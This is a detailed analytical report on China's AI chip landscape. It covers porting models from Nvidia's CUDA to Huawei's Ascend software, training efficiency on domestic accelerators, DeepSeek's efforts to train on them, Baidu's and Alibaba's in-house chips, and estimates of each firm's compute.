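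Broadband Breakfast reported that China objected to the guidance, which came just after the American and Chinese governments reached a trade truce in Geneva. China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be breaking Chinese law. Chinese companies therefore risk American penalties if they buy Ascends and Chinese penalties if they refuse them because of the guidance.

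The warning seems to have had little effect inside China, since sales of Ascends have grown every year. It matters more to companies with business in the United States and to buyers in other countries. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, where a bank or cloud operator may not want to risk losing access to American technology by buying a Chinese accelerator. If that keeps foreign buyers away, more of Huawei's limited output stays in China.

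## Moving models from Nvidia to Chinese chips

Developers wrote most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so a firm that buys Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its models to run on them. This adaptation works well enough for inference that DeepSeek now serves paying customers on the Ascend 950. Training has moved more slowly. Huawei has pretrained large models on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek reportedly failed to do the same in 2025 and is not known to have pretrained a whole model on them since.

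### CUDA and CANN

Most developers build models in PyTorch, a programming framework that breaks a model down into operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operator, the chip needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out. On Nvidia chips, programmers write kernels in CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia released in 2007. Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, describes its main parts, most of which have an equivalent on the Nvidia side:

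| Job | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new kernels | CUDA | AscendC, part of CANN |
| Ready-made kernels | Libraries such as cuBLAS | CANN operator library |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Connecting PyTorch to the chip | Built into PyTorch | torch_npu |
| Serving models to users | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend |

A model that uses only standard operators may need few changes, because torch_npu passes each operator to a CANN kernel. A model needs more work if CANN has no kernel for one of its operators or only a slow one, or if its developers bypassed PyTorch and wrote their own CUDA code for speed. Leading models contain a lot of such code. Serving software has to change too. vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of vLLM, a popular open-source program, and the field study found that it supports only some of the CUDA version's features, depending on the release.

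Other Chinese chipmakers have their own software layers. Moore Threads and MetaX designed theirs to resemble CUDA, so customers can reuse more of their old code.

### Rewriting the fastest routines

A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the Nvidia chip runs thousands of threads at once, switching to others when some are waiting for data. An Ascend leaves more of this scheduling to the programmer. According to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascends, each core typically has one unit for multiplying matrices and two vector units for other operations. A vector unit can only work on data the program has already loaded into a local buffer, which may hold 192 kilobytes. A kernel translated line by line from CUDA may therefore give the right answers but leave most of the chip idle.

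*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports how Ascend 910C chips performed when engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used them to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro further. V4 uses sparse attention, in which the model consults only a small, selected part of the earlier text for each token. This saves arithmetic but scatters the reads across memory. The chips' matrix units were over 90% busy during ordinary matrix multiplication, but in the sparse attention kernels the vector units spent only about 9.5% of the time calculating. The rest went on moving data and working out where to find it. These kernels took up about a quarter of all computing time, more than the two main kinds of matrix multiplication combined.

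One remedy is to fuse many small kernels into a few large ones, so that data stays on the chip between steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its current model, reports that most layers need 15 kernels to process a prompt and 11 to generate a token. Fusing leaves fewer kernels to port, but each one is harder to write.

DeepSeek also writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a language whose compiler can produce code for different chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for five of its own libraries, which handle tasks such as attention and communication between a model's experts. Other firms can now start from those kernels instead of writing their own.

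A developer starting a new model can also design it around the chip. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu Team did this for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. The Ascend's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the team made the dimensions of the model's matrices multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into these blocks after the software splits the matrices between chips. The team then compared about 10,000 designs in a simulator. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

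### Number formats and communication

The chips also differ in the number formats they support. V4 stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit floating-point numbers and calculates with 8-bit ones, but the 910C cannot calculate in 8-bit floating point. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide to serving the smaller V4 model on Ascends, therefore uses a version converted to 8-bit integers. At one byte each, its 284 billion parameters take up 284 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the 4-bit original, but still fit on a server with eight 910Bs. Engineers have to check that the conversion has not made the model's answers worse, because integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero. The Ascend 950 supports both of V4's formats, which makes the conversion largely unnecessary.

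Developers often also have to redesign how chips communicate. In Pangu Ultra MoE's cluster, the links inside a server are much faster than those between servers, so the Pangu Team split each exchange into two stages. Chips first copy tokens between servers, then distribute them among the experts inside each server. This sends some unnecessary data, but it moves most of the traffic to the faster links and lets the chips compute during both stages.

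A supernode also has fast links between servers. On one, before the engineers in Shenzhen improved their system, communication took up 52% of the time that the chips spent running kernels. Nearly half of that communication time came from combining results between chips that shared a layer or held copies of the same model, 37% from passing data between chips that held successive layers, and only 15% from sending tokens to experts. The faster links had solved the problem specific to mixture-of-experts models, but the engineers still had to reorganise the rest of the communication.

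### Checking results and surviving failures

Two chips can run the same model correctly and still give slightly different results, because computers round after every step and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but to 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. This seldom matters in a single answer, but the differences can grow during training because each step starts from the result of the one before.

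Engineers usually test each kernel against the Nvidia version, then train a small model on both chips and compare the loss, a measure of the model's errors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stricter standard. DeepSeek wrote kernels that give exactly the same result, to the last bit, in every run and in both training and inference, regardless of how many requests the chip is handling. If a run goes wrong, engineers can repeat it exactly to look for the cause.

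Large training runs go wrong even on familiar hardware. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the loss that kept returning after it restarted from an earlier checkpoint. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and suppressed them with two changes to the training method, without fully understanding why the changes worked. On a new platform, engineers also have to work out whether the chip or one of the new kernels caused the jump.

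Chips also break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on 6,000 accelerators would stop about every eight hours, so the software has to save progress often, find the faulty part and resume quickly. If Ascends or their software fail more often than H100s, interruptions would be proportionally more frequent.

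### Why inference moves first

Inference needs only the forward calculation, from prompt to answer. Training also runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which requires a second set of kernels. In the Shenzhen tests, the backward kernel for sparse attention was among the slowest.

Inference is also easier than training to move gradually. V4-Flash runs on eight chips, so a firm can put one Ascend server into service, send it a small share of requests and compare the answers. If the server fails, the firm can send those requests elsewhere. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks, and an unnoticed error can spoil all the work after it.

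DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for inference in its own service. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them, along with measurements from two hours of live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. Answers could start this quickly because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input tokens in earlier requests and cached the results.

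Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that an unnamed rival system started its answers in 205 milliseconds. DeepSeek earned about 118 yuan ($17) per card per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT priced at 250,000 yuan would earn back its purchase price in about three months of continuous use, before the cost of power, servers and staff. A firm that can keep the cards this busy therefore has good reason to port its inference software. The published code leaves out DeepSeek's cache system and part of its method for spreading requests across machines, so others can't simply copy the whole service.

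### How well training uses the chips

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into the calculations the model requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

The Pangu Team reports that it first processed 0.61 million tokens a second on about 4,000 Ascend 910Bs, at a utilisation of 18.9%. It later reached 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 chips, at 30.0%. Throughput per chip rose 60%, from 153 to 243 tokens a second, which matches the rise in utilisation.

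Pangu Ultra MoE uses about 39 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six operations per active parameter, its utilisation works out as follows:

1. Each token takes 6 × 39 billion = 234 billion operations.
2. At 1.46 million tokens a second, the cluster performs 342,000 trillion operations a second, or 57 trillion per chip.
3. A 910B's peak on 16-bit numbers is about 375 trillion, so the utilisation is about 15%.

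That is half of Huawei's figure. The simple rule leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and Huawei may also have assumed a lower peak speed. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the operations were counted in the same way.

Tokens per chip are a safer comparison for models of similar size. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540 tokens a second when they pre-trained V3, over six times as many as the 910Bs. Processing V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at Pangu's speed would take 6,000 Ascends 117 days, while DeepSeek did it in 54 days with 2,048 H800s. The H800's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of about 2.6 in the per-chip gap. The rest comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers and differences in software and the links between chips.

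The Shenzhen engineers started from published settings for training V4-Pro on Ascends, which gave a utilisation of 11.67%. They raised it to 34.22% by dividing the model differently, sharing work better between the accelerators and ordinary processors, and rewriting kernels. For a firm short of chips, that gain is almost equivalent to tripling its cluster. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. On 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, a run of that size would take about 128 days at the lower utilisation and 44 at the higher, if the chips performed as well in pretraining as they did in Shenzhen.

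### What firms have trained on Chinese chips

Company announcements often don't make clear whether a model was pretrained on Chinese chips, fine-tuned on them or only runs on them. Running a model requires only inference. Fine-tuning (part of the broader category of post-training) adjusts an already trained model using much less data than pretraining, so it tests whether the chips can do the backward calculation used in training, but not whether they can run reliably for months. Pretraining creates the initial model and usually takes most of the computing power.

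Huawei has the best-documented pretraining runs. Before the mixture-of-experts model, it trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. Such a model needs no traffic between experts, which helped Huawei reach a reported utilisation of about 50%. The run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Ascends can therefore complete a very large run, at least when Huawei, which designed them, manages the training and chooses a model that suits them.

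Other firms have published less. iFlytek, a speech technology company on the US Entity List since 2019, says it trains its Spark models entirely on Chinese hardware. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said in 2025 that the 910B was at first 20% as efficient as Nvidia's chips at training iFlytek's reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. Zhipu, which is also on the list, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Ascends from start to finish. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, roughly one-hundredth as many as V4-Pro.

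Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, trained its Ling models on several kinds of accelerator, switching between them depending on what was available. In a 2025 paper, its engineers estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 5.08 million yuan on cheaper chips and 6.35 million on high-end ones, a saving of 20%. They did not name the chips, but Bloomberg reported that they included Chinese ones from Alibaba and Huawei. The engineers also found that small differences in basic operations between platforms could make the training loss move in different directions, so they had to match the operations one by one.

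| Model | Trained by | Chips | Parameters | Tokens | Stage on these chips | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | Pretraining | About 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend 910Bs | 718 billion | – | All stages | 30.0% |
| Ling-Plus | Ant Group | Several unnamed types | 290 billion | 9 trillion | Pretraining | – |
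| GLM-Image | Zhipu | Ascends | 16 billion | – | All stages | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Ascend 910Cs | 1.6 trillion | – | Post-training | 34.2% |

Larger training runs on domestic chips may exist. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on them. But 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (September 2026), a Chinese technology report, found no confirmed case at 2 trillion parameters. It noted that the makers of the biggest Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had not advertised them as trained on domestic chips. Such a claim would be good publicity and would please Beijing, so the lack of one suggests that these companies used Nvidia hardware for at least much of the work.

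### DeepSeek's attempts

The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek earlier that year to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company ran into persistent technical problems, which the sources blamed on unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the company still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Ascends for inference.

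DeepSeek then began to prepare its models for Chinese chips before release. When it released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, it published important kernels in TileLang as well as CUDA, and Huawei and Cambricon announced support for the model the same day. It gave Huawei and other domestic firms early access to V4 but did not share the model with American chipmakers, according to Baptista's April 2026 Reuters coverage of the launch.

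TrendForce, a market research firm, called V4 the first model that Chinese chips as a group supported from launch day. That looks overstated given the announcements about V3.2-Exp, but the early access clearly helped. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well with V4 and that AMD's software had trouble for the first few days.

How DeepSeek trained V4 is less clear. DeepSeek reported in its paper that its method for spreading experts across chips sped up inference by 50% to 73% in tests on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. At the time, it published only the CUDA version of that code. Huawei said its own chips handled part of V4-Flash's training. That could mean some of the pretraining, or reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips for V4. In February, an American official had claimed that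 DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

Some websites have turned this into a much larger claim. LabIndex, an online directory of models, describes V4 as trained entirely on the Ascend 950PR without any Nvidia hardware. Huawei itself claimed only part of the smaller model. The 950PR also entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, too late for DeepSeek to have pretrained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on it and released a preview in April. The evidence for V4 comes to this:

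| Claim | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on Ascends | Yes, from launch day | Yes, from launch day |
| Post-trained on Ascends | Yes, by the Shenzhen institute | Yes, by the Shenzhen institute |
| Pretrained on Ascends | Unclear; Huawei says its chips did part of the training | No public evidence |

The press reported the post-training of V4-Pro in June 2026. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, presented it as progress in an area where Chinese chips had struggled. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cited the Shenzhen government's figure of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, probably for the same project that the institute's paper describes. The engineers adjusted every parameter of the model, which is much harder than fine-tuning a few. But they were teaching it to solve planning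 problems such as scheduling and transport, and the supervised stage used only about 10,000 examples.

V4-Pro's prices were an early test of whether Ascend chips would relieve DeepSeek's compute shortage. At the launch, DeepSeek said that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because high-end computing capacity was scarce, and that the price could fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrived in large numbers later in the year. In May it cut the output price from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6 without saying whether extra Ascends were the reason (ARY News, *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*). In August it raised the price to 27 yuan at peak times (Caixin Global, *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%*, 2026). The next month DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model that it said performed better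 (DeepSeek, 2026), and this more efficient model did more to lower the price than new hardware had.

DeepSeek now plans to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips again. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, reported in November that the company would use them to train its next-generation V5 model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) describes the 950 as the core hardware for the run.

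If DeepSeek receives all 160,000 950DTs it plans to install in Inner Mongolia, it will have plenty of arithmetic speed. At 35% utilisation, the chips could in theory repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about four days. Getting the chips and software to keep a run going for weeks on tens of thousands of accelerators will be harder. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

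### Complaints about CANN and Huawei's response

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Huawei's customers found CANN difficult to use and unstable, with frequent bugs and poor documentation. Programmers can usually find solutions to obscure CUDA errors online, but CANN has far fewer users, so engineers depended more on Huawei for answers.

Huawei responded by sending teams of engineers to customers, including Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent, to help move their code from CUDA, according to the same report. This can solve one customer's problems quickly, but Huawei has too few specialists to help every start-up, and their help was not enough for DeepSeek.

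Huawei's second response was to publish the software. In August 2025 it announced that it would make CANN open source, and later set a deadline of the end of the year. For the compiler, it promised to open only the interfaces. With the source code, a customer can trace an error into CANN and fix it without waiting for Huawei. Other developers can now also reuse DeepSeek's kernels and serving code, though its December release requires CANN 9.3, so firms on older versions have to upgrade first.

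Opinions of Huawei's software have improved. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR in October 2026, call it "already mature and well developed". They also found that the 950PR comes in several variants with different core counts and memory sizes, because Huawei sells chips that fall short of the full specification. A kernel tuned for one variant may run less well on another. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters in April that it remained hard to move developers away from Nvidia's software.

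### Can AI agents do the porting?

Porting kernels suits AI coding agents because a computer can check the result. The agent writes a kernel, compares its output with the original's, measures how long it takes to run and tries again. The engineers in Shenzhen built such an agent, AuraKernel, for the slowest kernels in V4. One of the hardest choices in an Ascend kernel is how to cut large tables into pieces that fit the local buffers. AuraKernel chooses the sizes with a mathematical solver instead of by trial and error.

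It is hard to tell how much work this saved. The engineers reached nearly three times the original speed on V4-Pro, but part of that gain came from dividing the model differently and rewriting kernels themselves. The figure also measures chip speed, not the engineers' time, which accounts for most of the cost of porting.

Agents should help small firms most, since those firms can't spare a team of kernel specialists and are unlikely to get one from Huawei. Agents are less useful for the problems that DeepSeek reportedly failed to solve in 2025. An agent can test a kernel in seconds or minutes, but a fault that appears only after days on thousands of chips takes too much time and hardware to reproduce for an agent to try many fixes.

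## AI firms that design their own chips

Baidu and Alibaba design accelerators and run their own models on them. ByteDance is reportedly developing a chip, and Tencent relies on the chipmaker Enflame, in which it is the largest shareholder. According to figures from the research firm IDC in 伯虎财经's *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (2026), Chinese suppliers shipped about 1.65 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin 116,000 each. Alibaba and Baidu together supplied 23% of the total.

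### Why a firm designs its own

A company that develops its own models knows what its chips need to do, so it can leave out what it doesn't need. If the chips will mostly generate text, they can have less computing power and more memory bandwidth. The simulated H20 variant produced a third more text at a quarter less cost, which suggests how much the right balance can help.

Cost is the other obvious reason. Chip suppliers earn high margins, and 超聚焦's *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (2026) points out that a buyer of Alibaba's or ByteDance's size pays them every year. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, once said that a bought chip cost $10,000 and that Baidu could make its own for 20,000 yuan (about $3,000). His figure probably excludes development costs. Assuming a design programme costs $500 million, saving $7,000 a chip would repay it after about 71,000 chips. Kunlunxin shipped more than that in 2025, but a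 start-up that needs 5,000 chips would lose heavily by designing its own.

In a shortage, control over who gets the chips may matter more than their price. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and then to close partners (陈, 2026, *阿里财报会释放对国产芯片信心，阿里云2030年目标保持不变*). Alibaba will also buy chips from other Chinese brands for inference.

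### From design to finished chip

Engineers lay out a chip with specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In late May 2025 the US government restricted these companies' sales of the software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July. Chinese designers can use the software today, but they know the US government can cut off their access within days.

Foundry access is a harder obstacle. Under the due diligence rule of January 2025, logic chips made on a 16-nanometre or newer process are presumed to belong in the upper control tier. Chinese firms cannot avoid this presumption by becoming approved or authorised designers, because BIS reserves that status for companies from Taiwan and certain countries friendly to the United States.

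The 2025 rule also let a foundry make chips for Chinese AI firms if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion, so a Chinese firm could order a chip with just over half as many. BIS narrowed this route in November 2026. A chip that exceeds the performance thresholds needs a licence in any case.

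The alternative to TSMC and Samsung is SMIC, whose best process is less dense than theirs and has lower yields. A firm that moves a design there has to redo much of the physical layout, because each foundry has its own design rules.

BIS controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, but a foreign factory can still package HBM with a processor that falls outside both control tiers. A Chinese firm therefore has the best chance of using foreign factories lawfully if it designs an inference chip with modest computing power and fast memory, much like the H20. BIS could still stop such a chip with a letter to the foundry, as it stopped the H20 with a letter to Nvidia.

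The designer then needs compilers, kernels and communication software. This is easier for a firm that only has to support its own models. Once it sells chips to others, it also has to support its customers' models. According to Caixin Global (2026), Kunlunxin's chips are relatively compatible with Nvidia's software.

### Baidu's Kunlun

Baidu has the oldest programme. In 2011 it formed a team to speed up AI calculations. It showed the first Kunlun chip in 2018 and made its chip division a separate company, Kunlunxin, in 2021. Samsung manufactured the first-generation chip on a 14-nanometre process.

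Baidu's current chip is the P800. Chinese press reports put its speed at about 345 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, slightly above the A100's. That gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,500, so a foreign foundry would need a licence to make it for Baidu. Its manufacturer is not publicly known. Caixin Global describes the next series as "fully local", which suggests that the P800 depends on foreign manufacturing or parts.

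In April 2025 Li announced a cluster of 30,000 P800s. At the P800's reported speed, the cluster has about as much computing power as 10,500 H100s. If it reached the 30% utilisation Huawei reported for training Pangu Ultra MoE, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about 12 days. Baidu said on its August 2026 earnings call that Kunlunxin had also delivered several P800 clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips since 2025 to customers in industries including finance, energy and manufacturing.

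Kunlunxin sells a large share of its chips outside Baidu. *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) cites a bank's figure of about 40% of 2025 revenue, while *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the share above half. Its outside customers include China Merchants Bank, the carmaker Geely, the phone maker vivo and China Mobile, which placed an order worth 1 billion yuan. Tencent is also a customer, according to an unnamed source cited in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026).

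Brokers estimate Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue at 3.5 billion yuan. Dividing that by IDC's estimate of 116,000 cards gives about 30,000 yuan a card, little more than a quarter of the price of an Ascend 910C. Either many of the cards were older and weaker than the P800, or Baidu paid a low internal price, or one of the two estimates is wrong. A prospectus would settle this, but Kunlunxin filed its application for a Hong Kong listing confidentially in January 2026.

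Kunlunxin made an unusual request in its share sale, asking investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned investment, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), citing The Information. An investor told 降噪NoNoise that this was a statement of intent with no deadline, and that access to scarce chips was partly a favour to shareholders. But Kunlunxin would have little need to ask if it could easily sell all the chips it makes. The same investor thought Kunlunxin wanted outside orders to show that it could do without Baidu.

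The next chip, the M100, is for inference. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Baidu planned to launch it in early 2026. Baidu now expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). The switch to local manufacturing may have caused the delay, but Baidu has not said so. The M300, for both training and inference, is due in 2027.

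### Alibaba's T-Head

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by combining C-Sky, a chip designer it had bought, with its own research team. At first, T-Head mainly supplied Alibaba.

Accelerators from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, became widely known in September 2025, when the state broadcaster CCTV showed a China Unicom data centre in Qinghai province. T-Head had supplied 16,384 of the roughly 23,000 accelerators there, or 72%. According to the broadcast, the chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM and links that run at 700 gigabytes a second, similar to Nvidia's H20. It draws 400 watts. The Wall Street Journal had reported in August that a Chinese manufacturer was making Alibaba's newest AI chip, whereas TSMC had made an earlier one.

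The current model is the Zhenwu M890, which Alibaba Cloud has rented out in supernodes since August 2026. Yam News (2026) reports that these supernodes had served more than 650 customers by early August. The service had only just opened, so a number this high may include users of T-Head's older chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both use the M890 for inference.

T-Head plans to start mass-producing the V900, which has three times the M890's computing performance, in the first quarter of 2027, and to follow it with the J900 in 2028. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴拟分拆平头哥赴港上市 已于9月11日保密递交上市申请* (2026) reports T-Head's claim that up to 500,000 V900s can work in one cluster. That is nearly twice as many accelerators as T-Head shipped in all of 2025, so for now it is a limit of the network design that Alibaba could not reach. T-Head also filed for a Hong Kong listing in September, again confidentially.

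### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance has looked for a foreign manufacturer for its chips at least twice. In June 2024 Reuters reported that it was working with the American chip designer Broadcom on a 5-nanometre accelerator that TSMC would make and that would comply with US export rules. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung about an inference chip and wanted at least 100,000 that year and eventually up to 350,000. The talks also covered Samsung's memory chips. ByteDance called the information about its chip project inaccurate. At the end of June, 超聚焦 still counted ByteDance among the large firms without a chip of their own.

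If ByteDance's chip project succeeds, Cambricon may be the first company to suffer, because ByteDance is one of its major customers. 降噪NoNoise warns that the project could make Cambricon's sales less steady.

Tencent announced an inference chip called Zixiao in 2021, but it has since depended mostly on other designers. The chip designer Enflame's prospectus for a Shanghai listing, filed in January 2026, shows that Tencent and its affiliates held about 20% of Enflame and that Tencent provided about 72% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. That revenue was roughly 390 million yuan, well under 1% of Tencent's 2025 capital expenditure, so Tencent depends far less on Enflame than Enflame does on Tencent.

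Tencent's stake in Enflame costs less than a design team would and lets Tencent influence what Enflame builds. But Enflame still has to obtain its own wafers and memory, and Tencent can't direct Enflame's output the way Alibaba directs T-Head's.

| Firm | Chip in use | Known volume | Main users | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Kunlun P800 | 116,000 cards of all Kunlun types in 2025 | Baidu, China Mobile, banks and manufacturers | M100 ready for mass production by end of 2026 |
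| Alibaba | Zhenwu M890 | 265,000 cards of earlier types in 2025 | Alibaba, its cloud customers, China Unicom | V900 in early 2027 |
| ByteDance | None announced by June 2026 | Reported target of 100,000 in 2026 | Itself | Unclear |
| Tencent | Enflame's chips | No count by customer | Tencent | More purchases from several suppliers |

### How much work the chips do

Baidu has come closest to disclosing how much of its computing runs on its own chips. Shen Dou, who runs its cloud business, said in November 2025 that most of Baidu's inference ran on the P800. At Alibaba, Wu expects T-Head to provide the great majority of the accelerators the company adds from 2027. The forecast gives little information about the machines Alibaba already has or the Nvidia chips it rents abroad.

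There is less evidence that these firms train models on their own chips. Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models, which read images and text, on more than 5,000 P800 chips. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and Baidu built the models on existing open models, so the work was less demanding than pretraining a leading model from scratch. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba was already training smaller models on its own chips and that Baidu was experimenting with the P800 for new versions of Ernie.

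On Alibaba's earnings call of 19 November 2026, Wu said that Qwen was training its next-generation model on T-Head chips. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) calls this a landmark, because Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference. But Wu also said that T-Head's chips would fully support training very large models in the first quarter of 2027, when the V900 enters production. The current run may therefore be for a smaller model, or only one stage of training a large one. In the same opening remarks, Wu presented the new 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4 Max but did not say which chips were used for it. No finished frontier model is yet known to have been trained entirely on Baidu's or Alibaba's own accelerators.

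### Do own designs relieve the shortage?

A new chip design doesn't add manufacturing capacity. If T-Head and Kunlunxin make their chips at SMIC and use Chinese HBM, they draw on the same supplies as Huawei, and each chip they gain may be one that Huawei or Cambricon loses. China would then have about as many accelerators as before, but Alibaba and Baidu would have a larger share of them.

Chinese chip designers probably compete harder for memory than for SMIC's wafers. If Huawei takes three-quarters of CXMT's HBM this year, as Epoch AI assumes, the rest would be enough for only about 80,000 chips like the Ascend 950DT across all other Chinese designers. Yet those designers shipped some 840,000 cards in 2025. They must be relying mostly on stored or smuggled HBM, on slower memory, or on chips with much less memory each.

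In some cases, though, a design does add to the total. A chip that Samsung lawfully made for ByteDance, using Samsung's own memory, would not reduce Huawei's supply. A chip that uses ordinary graphics memory avoids the tightest bottleneck, HBM, and one that suits its workload well generates more text with the same amount of HBM. Over several years, large and predictable orders from Alibaba and Baidu could also encourage Chinese chipmakers to expand their factories.

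Alibaba expects that expansion to take time. In November Wu lowered his growth forecast for its cloud business from 50% to between 30% and 45% for the next financial year, citing uncertainty in the global supply of AI chips. He expects growth above 50% to return in the second half of 2028, as T-Head's output increases. Baidu's executives also told analysts in August that chip supply could remain tight in the short term.

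## How much compute each firm has

None of the nine leading Chinese buyers publishes a full count of its accelerators, so outsiders infer the numbers from shipments, spending, filings, technical papers and leaks. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba each probably owned the equivalent of roughly 100,000 to 150,000 H100s at the end of 2025. DeepSeek had about 20,000 in mid-2026. By comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

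The ranges below are rough calculations, in H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed.

| Firm | Estimated stock | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 80,000–200,000 | End of 2025 | One year's purchases, scaled up |
| Tencent | 80,000–180,000 | End of 2025 | One year's purchases, scaled up |
| Alibaba | 70,000–180,000 | End of 2025 | Output of its own chips; Nvidia share assumed |
| Huawei | 35,000–175,000 | End of 2025 | Total output; share kept is a guess |
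| Baidu | 20,000–60,000 | End of 2025 | Output of its own chips; one announced cluster |
| DeepSeek | 15,000–35,000 | Mid-2026 | Leaked remarks by its founder |
| Moonshot | 10,000–40,000 | Mid-2026 | Size of its largest model |
| Zhipu | 5,000–35,000 | Spring 2026 | One unsourced claim |
| MiniMax | 2,000–20,000 | 2026 | Almost none |

The first four ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. The figures for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax include rented chips, because these firms probably own few of the accelerators they use. The other figures leave out chips rented abroad.

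### Converting a mixed stock to H100s

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out the usual conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second)

Epoch uses 16-bit speeds for chips that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers. By this formula, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but by memory bandwidth it counts as 1.2 H100s.

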